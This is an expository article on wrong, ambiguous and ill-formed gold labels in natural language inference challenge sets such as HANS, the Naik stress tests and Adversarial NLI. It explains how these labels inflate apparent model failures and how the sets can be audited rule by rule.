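# Wrong and Disputed Labels in NLP Challenge Sets: How Much Model Failure They Explain

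## What a challenge set tests and what its labels assume

Natural language inference (NLI) is a task in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops ways for computers to handle human language. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis, each usually a sentence long, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In an example from *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025), the premise "John likes Mary" entails "John knows Mary" and contradicts "John doesn't know Mary". The premise "John lives near Mary" is neutral towards "John knows Mary", since neighbours may never have met. The label depends on what a reasonable, attentive reader would plausibly infer, which is a looser standard than strict logic. Someone can like a person they don't know, but most readers of "John likes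 Mary" won't think of that.

To measure how well a model does this, researchers use a dataset of such pairs, called items. Each item has a gold label, the answer that counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. Gold labels often come from a majority vote among human annotators, as Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) note in *Lost in Inference*. The most important dataset here is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training items.

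A model can score well on MNLI by using a heuristic, a simple decision rule that often gives the right answer but fails on identifiable cases. One such rule is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 MNLI training items that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. The rule is right for about 89% of the training items it applies to, so training on them does little to push a model beyond it. The skew probably comes from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers asked for an entailed hypothesis may have reused the premise's words to save effort.

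Ordinary test items share the skew, so they can't expose the rule. A challenge set is a test set that researchers build to expose one suspected weakness, such as reliance on this rule. To do so, they give up the natural mix of easy and hard cases. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, traces such collections, under the name "test suites", back to work on machine translation around 1990. Some challenge sets consist of newly written items, while others, called stress tests, alter existing ones. For example, in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) appended phrases such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses to see whether a stray "not" would change the answers.

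### HANS and its headline result

McCoy and colleagues built the challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three heuristics. All three lead to the answer "entailment", and each fails on a predictable kind of sentence.

| Heuristic | What it assumes | An item where it is right | An item where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | The banker near the judge saw the actor → The banker saw the actor | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
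| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

The items come from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and so on. One template, roughly "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" → "The [noun 2] [verb]", produced the dancing senator example in the table. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, for a total of 30,000. Each template has one label, which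 all 1,000 of its items share.

They also tried to rule out other explanations for a failure. They chose nouns and verbs that could all plausibly go together, so that a model couldn't succeed just by spotting absurd hypotheses. Where a template needed a verb that takes a particular construction, they used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI's training data.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, where MNLI has three. McCoy and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral because they often found it unclear which of the two applied. For example, if the premise is "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the label could be neutral, because the actor may have helped the judge too. It could also be contradiction, because someone who reports only that the judge helped the actor normally implies that the actor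 didn't help the judge. The merged label avoids this choice, and a model trained on MNLI is marked correct for either answer.

Since every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, the lexical overlap heuristic predicts "entailment" for all 30,000 items. Half of the items are heuristic-breaking: their gold label is the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. A model that always followed the heuristic would score 0% on these items and 100% on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so the score on the heuristic-breaking half is the informative one.

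McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, with 84% accuracy on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, the models answered "entailment" almost everywhere. BERT scored 95%, 99% and 98% for the three heuristics on items whose gold label is entailment, but 16%, 4% and 16% on the heuristic-breaking items. The other three models did worse than BERT on most of the heuristic-breaking items, with scores between 1% and 11%.

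That was 2019. For BERT the result has held up well. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, retrained it on MNLI ten times and got "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items and an average accuracy of 52%, which works out to about 7% on the heuristic-breaking half. *UNMASK* (2026) reports similar figures from three further training runs. For larger models the picture is mixed, as these accuracies on the heuristic-breaking items show:

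| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 16% | 4% | 16% | McCoy and colleagues |
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | *UNMASK* |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, prompted | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-4, prompted | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% | Yuan and colleagues |

GPT-4 plainly doesn't answer "entailment" on every item, but some recent models still fail on the heuristic-breaking ones. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Llama and a Qwen model score 39.2% and 45.1% on these items after ordinary fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI.

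### From failure to heuristic, step by step

What do scores like BERT's show? McCoy and colleagues chose their words with some care. The models' behaviour, they wrote, is "consistent with the hypothesis" that the models have adopted the heuristics, although their abstract goes a little further. Later users of HANS often take the inference for granted. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for instance, treats a poor score as an indication that the model is likely using the heuristics. The claim that a particular heuristic causes a model's failures is an attribution, and it rests on more than the score. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

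1. On every heuristic-breaking item the gold label is the only defensible answer, so a model that answers "entailment" has made a mistake.
2. The mistake comes from how the model relates the two sentences, and not from the format of the test.
3. The mistake doesn't come from some other difficulty that the heuristic-breaking items happen to share.
4. Across the whole set, the model's answers match what the heuristic would give.
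5. Therefore the heuristic causes the failures.

HANS tests the match in step 4 directly, and for BERT the match is very close. Test format is also a minor concern for BERT, because a model fine-tuned on MNLI outputs only one of the three labels. It is a bigger concern for models that answer a written prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (how that capacity shows on a given occasion), and points out that prompt wording or output constraints can make a model fail a test of something it can do.

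A more serious possibility is that the items in a challenge set share some other difficulty. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared HANS with ordinary MNLI items that also have high word overlap and a gold label other than entailment. BERT scored 12.9% on the HANS items and 82.5% on the MNLI ones. A model that answered "entailment" whenever the words overlapped should have failed on both. Their explanation is that HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that open with "probably", so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar grammar.

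However, some of the 82.5% may itself come from a heuristic, and it's hard to say how much. McCoy and colleagues had noticed that 133 of the 261 contradicting items in MNLI's training data have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care" → "I care"). A model could get those right by combining the overlap shortcut with a second one about negation.

The step at issue is the first, that the gold label is the only defensible answer. It comes first because it decides what counts as a failure. It is easy to overlook because a bad label on a heuristic-breaking item produces the very evidence that the challenge set is meant to collect. Suppose an item is labeled "non-entailment" but a careful reader would say "entailment". A model that only counts shared words answers "entailment", and so does a model that understands both sentences. Both are marked wrong, and both failures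 count as evidence that the model uses the heuristic. In the other half of HANS, an item with a bad label is labeled "entailment" when a careful reader would say "non-entailment". A model that agrees with the careful reader is marked wrong and looks less like a follower of the heuristic, so only bad labels on heuristic-breaking items can make the case for the heuristic look stronger than it is.

Retraining a model on challenge items doesn't show whether their labels are right, because a model can learn a consistent wrong label about as easily as a consistent right one. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items from HANS's own 30 templates to MNLI's training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% throughout. This is good evidence that BERT can learn the distinctions and that MNLI's original training data had not taught them. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) generalizes this method,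 using a little training on challenge items to help distinguish a gap in the training data from a weakness of the model.

Jayaweera and Dorr observe that most NLI research assumes a single true answer for each pair, even though annotators often disagree. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI items on which Llama 3.1 405B had been marked wrong and found at least some room for interpretation in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 annotators had given the same answer as the model. In another, the majority of the 100 agreed with the model rather than with the official MNLI label. The sample is small, the researchers judged it themselves, and MNLI is an ordinary dataset with messier sentences than HANS. Still, the result suggests that as models improve, label problems make up a growing share of the failures that remain.

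### Three kinds of flawed item

An item can break the single-answer assumption in different ways, and they call for different repairs.

A label is **wrong** when the item has a good answer and the label is a different one. For *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 MNLI items and explained each choice. In one item, the premise is that certain people made little effort to convert the locals to Christianity, despite the Jesuits' presence in Asia, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, with an explanation that had nothing to do with the text. At least a month later, all four rejected that explanation, including the annotator who wrote it. The entailment label was an error because the reason given for it did not hold up. It was one annotator's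 vote and never the item's gold label, but similar errors do become gold labels when the procedure doesn't catch them. In a set built from templates, one faulty rule can mislabel 1,000 items at once.

An ambiguous item is one whose text supports more than one label. Jayaweera and Dorr discuss a premise about an organisation that hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people when a new building opens, with the hypothesis that there is already a waiting list for the building. Some readers take the premise to imply a waiting list and answer entailment, while others stick to what the premise states and answer neutral. When annotators' labels differ for valid reasons like these, the difference is called human label variation.

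**An ill-formed item** fits no label because it doesn't pose a proper problem. The clearest case is a hypothesis that is itself a question, as in a made-up pair with the premise "The lawyer called the judge" and the hypothesis "Did the judge answer?". A question is neither true nor false, so the premise can't make it true or false. Fragments and garbled sentences cause similar trouble. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let their annotators answer "I don't know" when none of the three labels seemed suitable. The annotators gave that answer 331 times, though in some cases they may just have been unsure about a well-formed item.

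It isn't always obvious which kind a case is. Jayaweera and Dorr also present a premise in which sunlight turns a woman's auburn hair to gold, with a hypothesis that says her hair became golden "then the sunlight hit it". As written, the hypothesis puts the events in the wrong order. Jayaweera and Dorr think that annotators who answer entailment here are probably misled by the shared words, which would mean that people use the same heuristic that HANS tests for in models. But "then" is one letter away from "when" and may be a typo. If so, those annotators may have corrected the sentence as they read it, and the error is in the item. Until someone finds out why the annotators disagreed, it is safer to call the item disputed.

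The distinction matters because each problem needs a different repair. A wrong label can be corrected, and rescoring the model's old answer against the new label may turn an apparent failure into a success. An ill-formed item has to be removed, since no answer to it is evidence about the model's inference. An ambiguous item has no single correct label, so changing the waiting-list item from neutral to entailment would just mark the other half of its careful readers wrong.

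HANS merges neutral and contradiction into a single non-entailment label, which helps with some ambiguous items. Jayaweera and Dorr point out that "John likes Mary" might describe a fan's distant admiration for a celebrity, in which case "John doesn't know Mary" is neutral rather than a contradiction. Both readings count as non-entailment, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the merged label. Merging doesn't help with the waiting-list item, which is ambiguous between entailment and neutral. Every heuristic-breaking item in HANS depends on that same distinction.

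## Tracing where the labels came from in rule-built test sets

Anyone who doubts a challenge-set result should first find out what produced its labels. They should look at how the original paper describes building the data, including in its footnotes, appendices and code, because later descriptions are often too short to help. For example, Madaan and colleagues describe the HANS templates as designed to generate examples that heuristics can't solve, which is true of only half of them. It is worth recording whether a person or a rule chose each label, and how many of the finished items anyone checked.

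Test sets whose labels were chosen by a rule can contain item-level and rule-level faults. An item-level fault affects a single item, for instance because an annotator made a mistake. A rule-level fault lies in the procedure that generated the items, so it affects every item the procedure handles the same way. Item-level faults tend to be scattered across the test set, where they lower a good model's score a little everywhere. A rule-level fault can make a good model fail on one whole construction, which looks just like the specific weaknesses that challenge sets are built to find.

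### Templates: one decision, a thousand labels

McCoy and colleagues gave each HANS template a single label, and that label often depends on a list of words in *templates.py*, the code that fills the slots. One list contains verbs after which a clause may be false ("hoped", "claimed", "thought", "believed", "said", "assumed"), and another contains verbs after which it must be true ("forgot", "learned", "remembered", "knew"). Moving a verb from one list to the other would flip the label of every item that uses it.

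Many of the templates produce labels that are beyond dispute. For example, "The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't entail "The artist mentioned the senators" on any reading. A few of the heuristic-breaking templates do allow a second reading, but some of these are more open to dispute than others.

One HANS template leaves out a comma, as in the premise "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", which is paired with the hypothesis "The actors presented the professors". Most readers will at first take "the professors" as the object of "presented". Then they reach "advised", which has no subject on that reading, and have to start again. The only grammatical reading is that the professors advised the manager before the actors presented, so non-entailment is the right label. But people tend to keep the first reading. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Christianson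 and others in which participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. Those answers look like misreadings, and so would most "entailment" answers to the HANS item.

A somewhat better objection to this template is that the premise looks like a typo. Other HANS templates put a comma after an opening clause. A reader trying to repair the sentence could add the comma, but could also add "they" to get "Before the actors presented the professors, they advised the manager", which makes the answer entailment. This seems like a stretch to methodical readers, but an annotator could reasonably object to the item's form.

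Clauses under "said" are more debatable. The premise "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" leaves open whether the lawyer did see the banker, since the tourists may be lying or mistaken. The non-entailment label is therefore logically correct. But the NLI standard is what a reasonable reader would infer, and people believe most of what others tell them, so a reader who answers "entailment" is reasonably trusting the tourists. The same reader would have much less reason to answer "entailment" if the tourists had only hoped that the lawyer saw the banker, although "hoped" is in the same list. Such a list can also be checked against collected human judgments. Kane, Gantt and White (2021), in *Intensional Gaps*, use MegaVeridicality, a dataset of people's judgments of whether a clause is true given the verb above it, for a wide range of English verbs.

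"Unless" appears in two heuristic-breaking templates, and only one of them is a problem. In the first, the hypothesis is the "unless" clause, and nobody should infer from "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" that the senators ran. In the second, the hypothesis is the main clause, so the premise "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors helped the bankers" is paired with "The doctors helped the bankers". A reader might take the "unless" clause as a remote exception and the main clause as what presumably happened. The second template also uses "if", and "If the authors saw the students, the doctors helped the bankers" gives far less support to the same hypothesis.

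The most disputable label is the one for "probably". Whether "Probably the artists saw the authors" entails "The artists saw the authors" depends on whether the hypothesis must be certain given the premise or only likely. Both standards are defensible, so this looks like genuine ambiguity. But the other adverbs in the list, "supposedly", "maybe" and "hopefully", don't make the hypothesis nearly as likely. If the code draws the four words evenly, the dispute covers about 250 of the template's 1,000 items. As with "unless", the problem comes from one word in one slot, so a check of whole templates can miss it.

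Some labels in the entailment half of HANS are also doubtful. The code lists "before" as a word that guarantees the clause after it is true, but in "The restaurant closed before the guest paid", the guest may never have paid. Wrong labels in this half matter less here because they can't exaggerate the evidence that models use the heuristic.

Reading the code can also reveal risks that a paper's example sentences don't show. The heuristic-breaking template for relative clauses under lexical overlap has twelve versions. In one, the premise is "The actor who the judge [verb 1] [verb 2] the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The judge [verb 2] the actor". The non-entailment label is right when the two verbs differ, but the function that fills the slots draws each verb separately from the same list of 16 and doesn't check for repeats. If it draws "saw" twice, the premise is "The actor who the judge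 saw saw the lawyer", the hypothesis is "The judge saw the actor", and the label is wrong. One other version has the same weakness. Together they would produce about 10 wrong labels per 1,000 items from this template (2/12 × 1/16), unless a later script removes premises with a repeated word. Searching the released file for repeated verbs would show whether it contains any of these errors.

### Rewriting existing items: inherited and new labels

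A stress test starts from items that already have labels, so we also need to know whether the researchers kept the old label or assigned a new one. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) did both in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They read samples of MNLI items that a leading model of the time had got wrong, sorted the errors by apparent cause, and wrote rules to generate many more items around six of the causes.

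| Stress test | Alteration | Label | Reported human check of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replace an adjective or noun with its antonym | New, always contradiction | Majority agreed on 86% of 100 items |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number, or add "more than" or "less than" | New, set by rule | Majority agreed on 91% of 100 items |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Inherited from MNLI | 91% agreement |
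| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Inherited from MNLI | No separate figure |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | Inherited from MNLI | 85% agreement |
| Spelling errors | Misspell one word of the hypothesis | Inherited from MNLI | No separate figure |

For the antonym test, the original MNLI sentence becomes the premise and the altered sentence becomes the hypothesis. An algorithm first selects the sense in which the sentence seems to use a word, then picks an antonym from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. If the selected sense is wrong, the label usually is too. In a made-up case, "She carried a light jacket" becomes "She carried a dark jacket". The algorithm has selected the color sense of "light", but the sentence was about weight. A thin jacket can be dark, so the right label is neutral. Naik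 and colleagues list other ways for the swap to fail, including metaphors, statements of belief and conversational filler. In one of their examples, "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", the swap replaces "yes" with "no".

Three annotators reviewed 100 of these pairs, and no majority supported the contradiction label for 14 of them. If the sample is representative, the same is true of about 460 of the 3,295 antonym pairs, though with only 100 items the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 22%. That is a large share for a test that gives every item the same gold label. If a model correctly answers "neutral" to the jacket item, its answer is counted as a failure to understand antonyms.

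For the numerical test, Naik and colleagues took new premises from a collection of algebra word problems. The premise "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" yields the entailed hypothesis that Tim has less than 750 pounds. The program makes a contradiction by either just changing a number or putting "more than" or "less than" before the original number. It makes a neutral item by swapping the premise and hypothesis of an entailed pair. These rules work well for plain quantities but less well for numbers that aren't quantities, such as years. "The shop opened in 1998" would become "The shop opened in less than 2005", which is unnatural English. Changing a number may also not produce a strict contradiction, because someone with 350 pounds of cement does have 200 pounds, even if few people would say it that way.

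Naik and colleagues report only an average over all the rules for this test, which is 91% agreement. If each of the three labels accounts for a third of the items, the nine items without majority support could be spread evenly, leaving about 9% of each label's items in doubt. They could also all come from one label, leaving 27% of its items in doubt and none of the others. These two cases would need quite different repairs.

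The word overlap, negation and length mismatch tests all use "and" to add a statement that is always true, such as "true is true", to a sentence. The addition doesn't change when the sentence is true, so the old label should still apply. Naik and colleagues worried that such odd additions might confuse people, so they had three annotators label altered pairs. The annotators agreed with the gold label 91% of the time for word overlap and 85% for length mismatch, which Naik and colleagues consider similar to the agreement reported for MNLI itself. One would have to compare the same items before and after the alteration to learn how much of the remaining disagreement the additions caused.

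The logic depends on where the added phrase attaches. If "and true is true" is added to the hypothesis "Jon said he was leaving", a reader can take the added words as part of what Jon said. The premise may well establish that Jon said he was leaving, but it won't establish that he also said "true is true". On that reading, an entailed hypothesis has become neutral, but its label is still entailment.

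A more general weakness is that test sets inherit any faults in the labels they reuse. Naik and colleagues judged that 6% of the errors in their sample came from items whose correct answer was unclear to humans. They did not build a stress test around ambiguity because they thought it unreasonable to expect models to handle it. But the three tests with added phrases alter every item in MNLI's development set, which researchers use to evaluate models during development. All three tests therefore include the ambiguous items and any wrong labels, so one badly labeled item can produce what look like three separate model failures.

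The spelling test also inherits its labels. The program picks a random word in the hypothesis and either swaps two neighboring letters or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The result is usually a harmless typo such as "teh", but occasionally it's another English word, as when "The man fed the cat" becomes "The man fed the car". A model that takes the new sentence literally and rejects it is correct, but the test counts a model as right if it guesses the intended word.

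The table includes two kinds of human check. Annotators judged whether a proposed label was correct for the antonym and numerical tests, but chose a label themselves for word overlap and length mismatch. People find it easier to accept a proposed answer than to reach it on their own, so agreement with a proposed label is probably weaker evidence, and the 86% for antonyms may be somewhat high.

### Word replacement with a check of every item

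Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, also generated their items by rule, but then had people judge all of them. Their premises come from SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), an older dataset of 570,000 pairs whose premises are image captions. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. A synonym or a more general term should give entailment, while an antonym or a competing term of the same type, such as "electric guitar" for "saxophone", should give a contradiction. To remove nonsense, they dropped sentences where the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. This catches cases like "Michael Syria", which a rule for swapping countries would produce from "Michael Jordan".

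Three crowd workers then answered three yes/no questions about each pair:

1. Do the two sentences describe the same event?
2. Does the hypothesis add new information to the premise?
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical?

Glockner and colleagues discarded a pair if any worker answered yes to the third question. Otherwise they converted each worker's answers into a label. "No" to the first question meant contradiction. "Yes" to the first meant neutral if the hypothesis added information and entailment if it didn't. The majority label became the gold label. This left 8,193 items, with 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs.

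People therefore chose the final label, so a bad swap could no longer determine it automatically. In the jacket example, workers would have had a chance to correct the program's label. Applying the third question strictly also handles ill-formed items much better than a majority vote would.

Glockner and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 and an estimated human accuracy of 94.1%. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would give, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. SNLI has a higher kappa, 0.67, but a lower estimated human accuracy, 87.7%. How can people agree less and still be more accurate? The answer lies in the formula:

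$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected if they answered at random in the same overall proportions. In the new set, 87% of the labels are contradictions, so chance agreement is about 78%, and a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to actual agreement of about 91%. SNLI's labels are nearly balanced, so chance agreement is about 33%, and a kappa of 0.67 corresponds to actual agreement of only about 78%. These estimates assume that individual votes fell in roughly the same proportions as the gold labels. Kappa values are therefore not directly comparable between sets with very different label balances.

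Checking every item doesn't catch a fault in the instructions, because all the workers follow the same ones. Glockner and colleagues adopted SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. They give the example of "The president visited Alabama" and "The president visited Mississippi". These sentences contradict each other under the convention, but would be neutral in older datasets without it, since a president can visit both states. The first question builds the convention into the labels. A worker who thinks the sentences describe different events that may both have happened answers "no", which counts as a contradiction.

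This affects most of the set. A model that answers "neutral" to the saxophone and guitar pair may fail to distinguish the two instruments, or it may distinguish them but allow for a man holding both. The label is fair for a model trained on SNLI, because the training data follow the same convention. But when a model is given only a prompt asking whether one sentence contradicts another, the gold label depends on an assumption the prompt doesn't state.

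### Inspecting items rule by rule

All of these sets can be audited in about the same way. (Sets whose builders kept only the items that fooled a model need further checks, because the selection itself can favor bad labels.)

1. Group the items by the rule that generated them, down to the key word where a template uses a list. The released HANS file records the template behind each item, which makes this easy.
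2. Write down for each group whether its labels are inherited, set by rule or chosen by people, and under what instructions.
3. Read the rule itself and look for inputs that its designers may not have expected, such as a word with two senses or the same verb in two slots.
4. Take several items from every group, hide the labels, answer the items and compare.
5. Where an answer differs from the label, look at more items from that group to see whether the fault is in the rule or only in the item.

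Reading a random sample without first grouping the items can easily miss a rare rule. The "probably" items in HANS number about 250 out of 30,000, or 0.83%. A random sample of 100 has about a 43% chance (0.9917 to the power of 100) of containing none of them and a 36% chance of containing exactly one. A reader who saw a single questionable label among 100 might treat it as an isolated slip, even though the same question applies to all 250 or so items. Only about one sample in five would contain two or more and hint at a pattern.

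Sampling from every group ensures that none is missed by chance. For a study of human performance, McCoy and colleagues divided HANS into 114 categories, one for each variation of a template and each key word, and gave three linguists one item from every category. This takes only 14 more items than the random sample and is certain to include "probably".

Checking one item per group is enough only when a fault affects the whole group. If 14% of a group's labels are bad, as in the antonym sample, a reader who checks five items will miss the problem 47% of the time, and one who checks twenty will miss it 5% of the time. Rarer faults soon become impractical to find by sampling. The repeated verb in the relative-clause template would affect one item in 16 in each of the two versions at risk, so a reader who checked twenty items from one of those versions would still miss it 28% of the time. Reading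 the rule or searching the file for repeated verbs takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on which items are sampled.

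## Why choosing items that fool a model gathers bad labels

Some researchers build a challenge set by running a model on candidate items and keeping only those where its answer differs from the label. This quickly finds both the model's weaknesses and bad labels, because an item with a wrong label enters the set as a model failure when the model answers it correctly.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the share of candidates with a wrong label, and let $a$ be the probability that the model gives the answer a careful reader would give. Suppose for now that there are only two labels, as in HANS, and that the model is equally accurate whether or not an item's label is right. A mislabeled item looks like a failure whenever the model is right, which has probability $a$. A correctly labeled item looks like a failure whenever the model is wrong, which has probability $1-a$.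 The mislabeled share of all apparent failures is therefore

$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

If 5% of 10,000 candidate items are mislabeled and a model is right 95% of the time, it will answer 475 of the 500 mislabeled items correctly but appear to fail them. It will also get 475 of the 9,500 correctly labeled items wrong. Half of the 950 apparent failures are therefore bad labels, compared with 5% of all candidates. A perfect model would score 50% on a test set made of those 950 items.

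The share rises steeply as models improve. With 5% of candidates mislabeled, the formula gives:

| Model's true accuracy | Candidates that appear to fool it | Mislabeled share of those |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32% | 11% |
| 80% | 23% | 17% |
| 90% | 14% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 84% |

A better model makes fewer real mistakes, but the labels are wrong as often as before. A method that worked well against a weak model can therefore produce a test set with mostly wrong labels when used against a strong one, even if the item writers are just as careful. Half of the selected items have wrong labels when the model's error rate equals the error rate of the labels.

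The example's simplifying assumption of two labels makes little difference. With three, a model can also miss a mislabeled item by choosing the third label, which raises the mislabeled share of apparent failures from 50% to about 51%. The assumption that the model is equally accurate on mislabeled and correctly labeled items matters more. Mislabeled items are often confusing, and a model that misreads one in the same way as its writer will agree with the bad label, which keeps the item out of the set. If the model in the two-label example were right on only 70% of the mislabeled items, their share of the apparent failures would be 42% instead of 50%.

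### Programs that search for a word swap

The problem can get worse when a program searches for the items. A common method starts from an item that the model gets right, replaces words with near-synonyms and stops as soon as the model's answer changes. The altered item keeps its old label, on the assumption that the replacements preserved the meaning.

Suppose the premise is "The chef served the soup hot" and the hypothesis is "The soup was hot". The program first replaces "hot" in the hypothesis with "warm", and the model still answers "entailment". It then tries "spicy", and the model answers "neutral". The program records a success, but "neutral" is correct because hot soup needn't be spicy. The search stopped at "spicy" because that swap changed the meaning.

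The number of tries matters a lot, because many tries can make a nearly perfect model look very fragile. If a program can try 20 independent swaps per item, each swap has a 5% chance of making the old label wrong, and the model is right 99% of the time, the program will appear to fool the model on about 70% of items. Of those successes, 84% will be mislabeled. Without any bad labels, the same search would succeed on only about 18% of items.

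The 5% is only an illustration, and the error rate for real swaps can be higher. In Naik and colleagues' antonym test, 14% of the sampled labels failed human review, even though no model had helped select those pairs. If 14% of labels are wrong and a model is 90% accurate, the formula gives a mislabeled share of 59% among the failures. This figure is based on antonym swaps, so it isn't an estimate for synonym methods in general.

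Having people review a random sample of all the swaps estimates $e$, which can look too small to matter. To learn how many of the successes are real, people have to label the successes, ideally without seeing the original labels.

### How Adversarial NLI checks its items

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used human writers to build a large dataset of this kind, usually called ANLI. Each writer received a premise passage and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis meant to fit the label but fool a model. The writer saw the model's probability for each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the second and third. The first round used BERT. The later rounds used groups of RoBERTa models (a stronger successor to BERT), also trained on data from earlier rounds.

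Two other people, called verifiers, then labeled every item that had fooled the model. If both chose the writer's label, the item passed. If only one did, a third verifier broke the tie. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, the item could go into the training data only, and if no verifiers agreed, Nie and colleagues discarded it. The development and test sets contain only items that fooled the model and passed. Writers also earned a bonus for each item that passed, so they had a reason not to submit bad labels.

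The verifiers rejected a lot. In this table, the third and fourth columns are shares of all the examples that writers produced, and the last column follows from them:

| Round | Model | Appeared to fool the model | Confirmed by verifiers | Apparent successes not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |

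This looks very much like the selection effect. Between the first two rounds, confirmed failures fell by 56%, while unconfirmed ones fell by only 25%. If we treat every unconfirmed item as mislabeled, the formula gives a label error rate of about 14% and a model accuracy of 79% in the first round, and an error rate of 9% and an accuracy of 91% in the second. So the writers seem to have produced fewer bad labels in the second round, but those labels still made up a larger share of the apparent failures because the model had improved.

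These rough estimates probably overstate the label error rates, because a verifier in a hurry can reject a good item, especially one that requires a difficult inference. But Nie and colleagues have other evidence that the rejected items were noisy. They trained models on equal-sized samples of confirmed and unconfirmed items, and in the later rounds the models trained on unconfirmed items did no better than random guessing.

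### What gets past the verifiers

Suppose that half of the apparent successes are mislabeled, and that a verifier accepts a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If two verifiers judge independently and both must agree with the writer, about 5% of the surviving items are mislabeled, but the rule discards 19% of the correctly labeled ones. ANLI's tie-break would keep 97% of the correctly labeled items, but about 10% of the surviving items would be mislabeled.

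The rule is much less effective at removing ambiguous items. If 40% of careful readers would choose the writer's label and the other 60% would choose the model's answer, the item still passes 35% of the time. Writers are also likely to find such items, because the model counts as fooled when its answer fits the other reading.

The published agreement figures show how often a verifier disagreed with a gold label that survived. In the development and test sets, the writer and the first two verifiers either all chose the same label or split two to one. If a share $x$ of the items split, the average agreement between two annotators is $1 - 2x/3$. The three labels are balanced, so chance agreement is about $1/3$, and Fleiss' kappa simplifies to

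$$\kappa = \frac{(1 - 2x/3) - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} = 1 - x$$

Nie and colleagues report kappas of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 for the three rounds, which means that about 28%, 31% and 32% of the items had a verifier who disagreed with the gold label. The rates at which verifiers matched the writer's label (86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9%) imply the same shares. Nie and colleagues compare these rates with 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MNLI, but the comparison favors ANLI because its average excludes the items that its verifiers rejected.

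A verifier's dissent doesn't prove that a label is wrong. One passage describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth as a lawyer and politician and as the elder brother of a novelist. The hypothesis is that he has a brother who was a novelist and a politician. The gold label is "neutral", but the model and one verifier answered "entailment". The verifier probably took the wrong brother to be the politician, and the gold label looks right.

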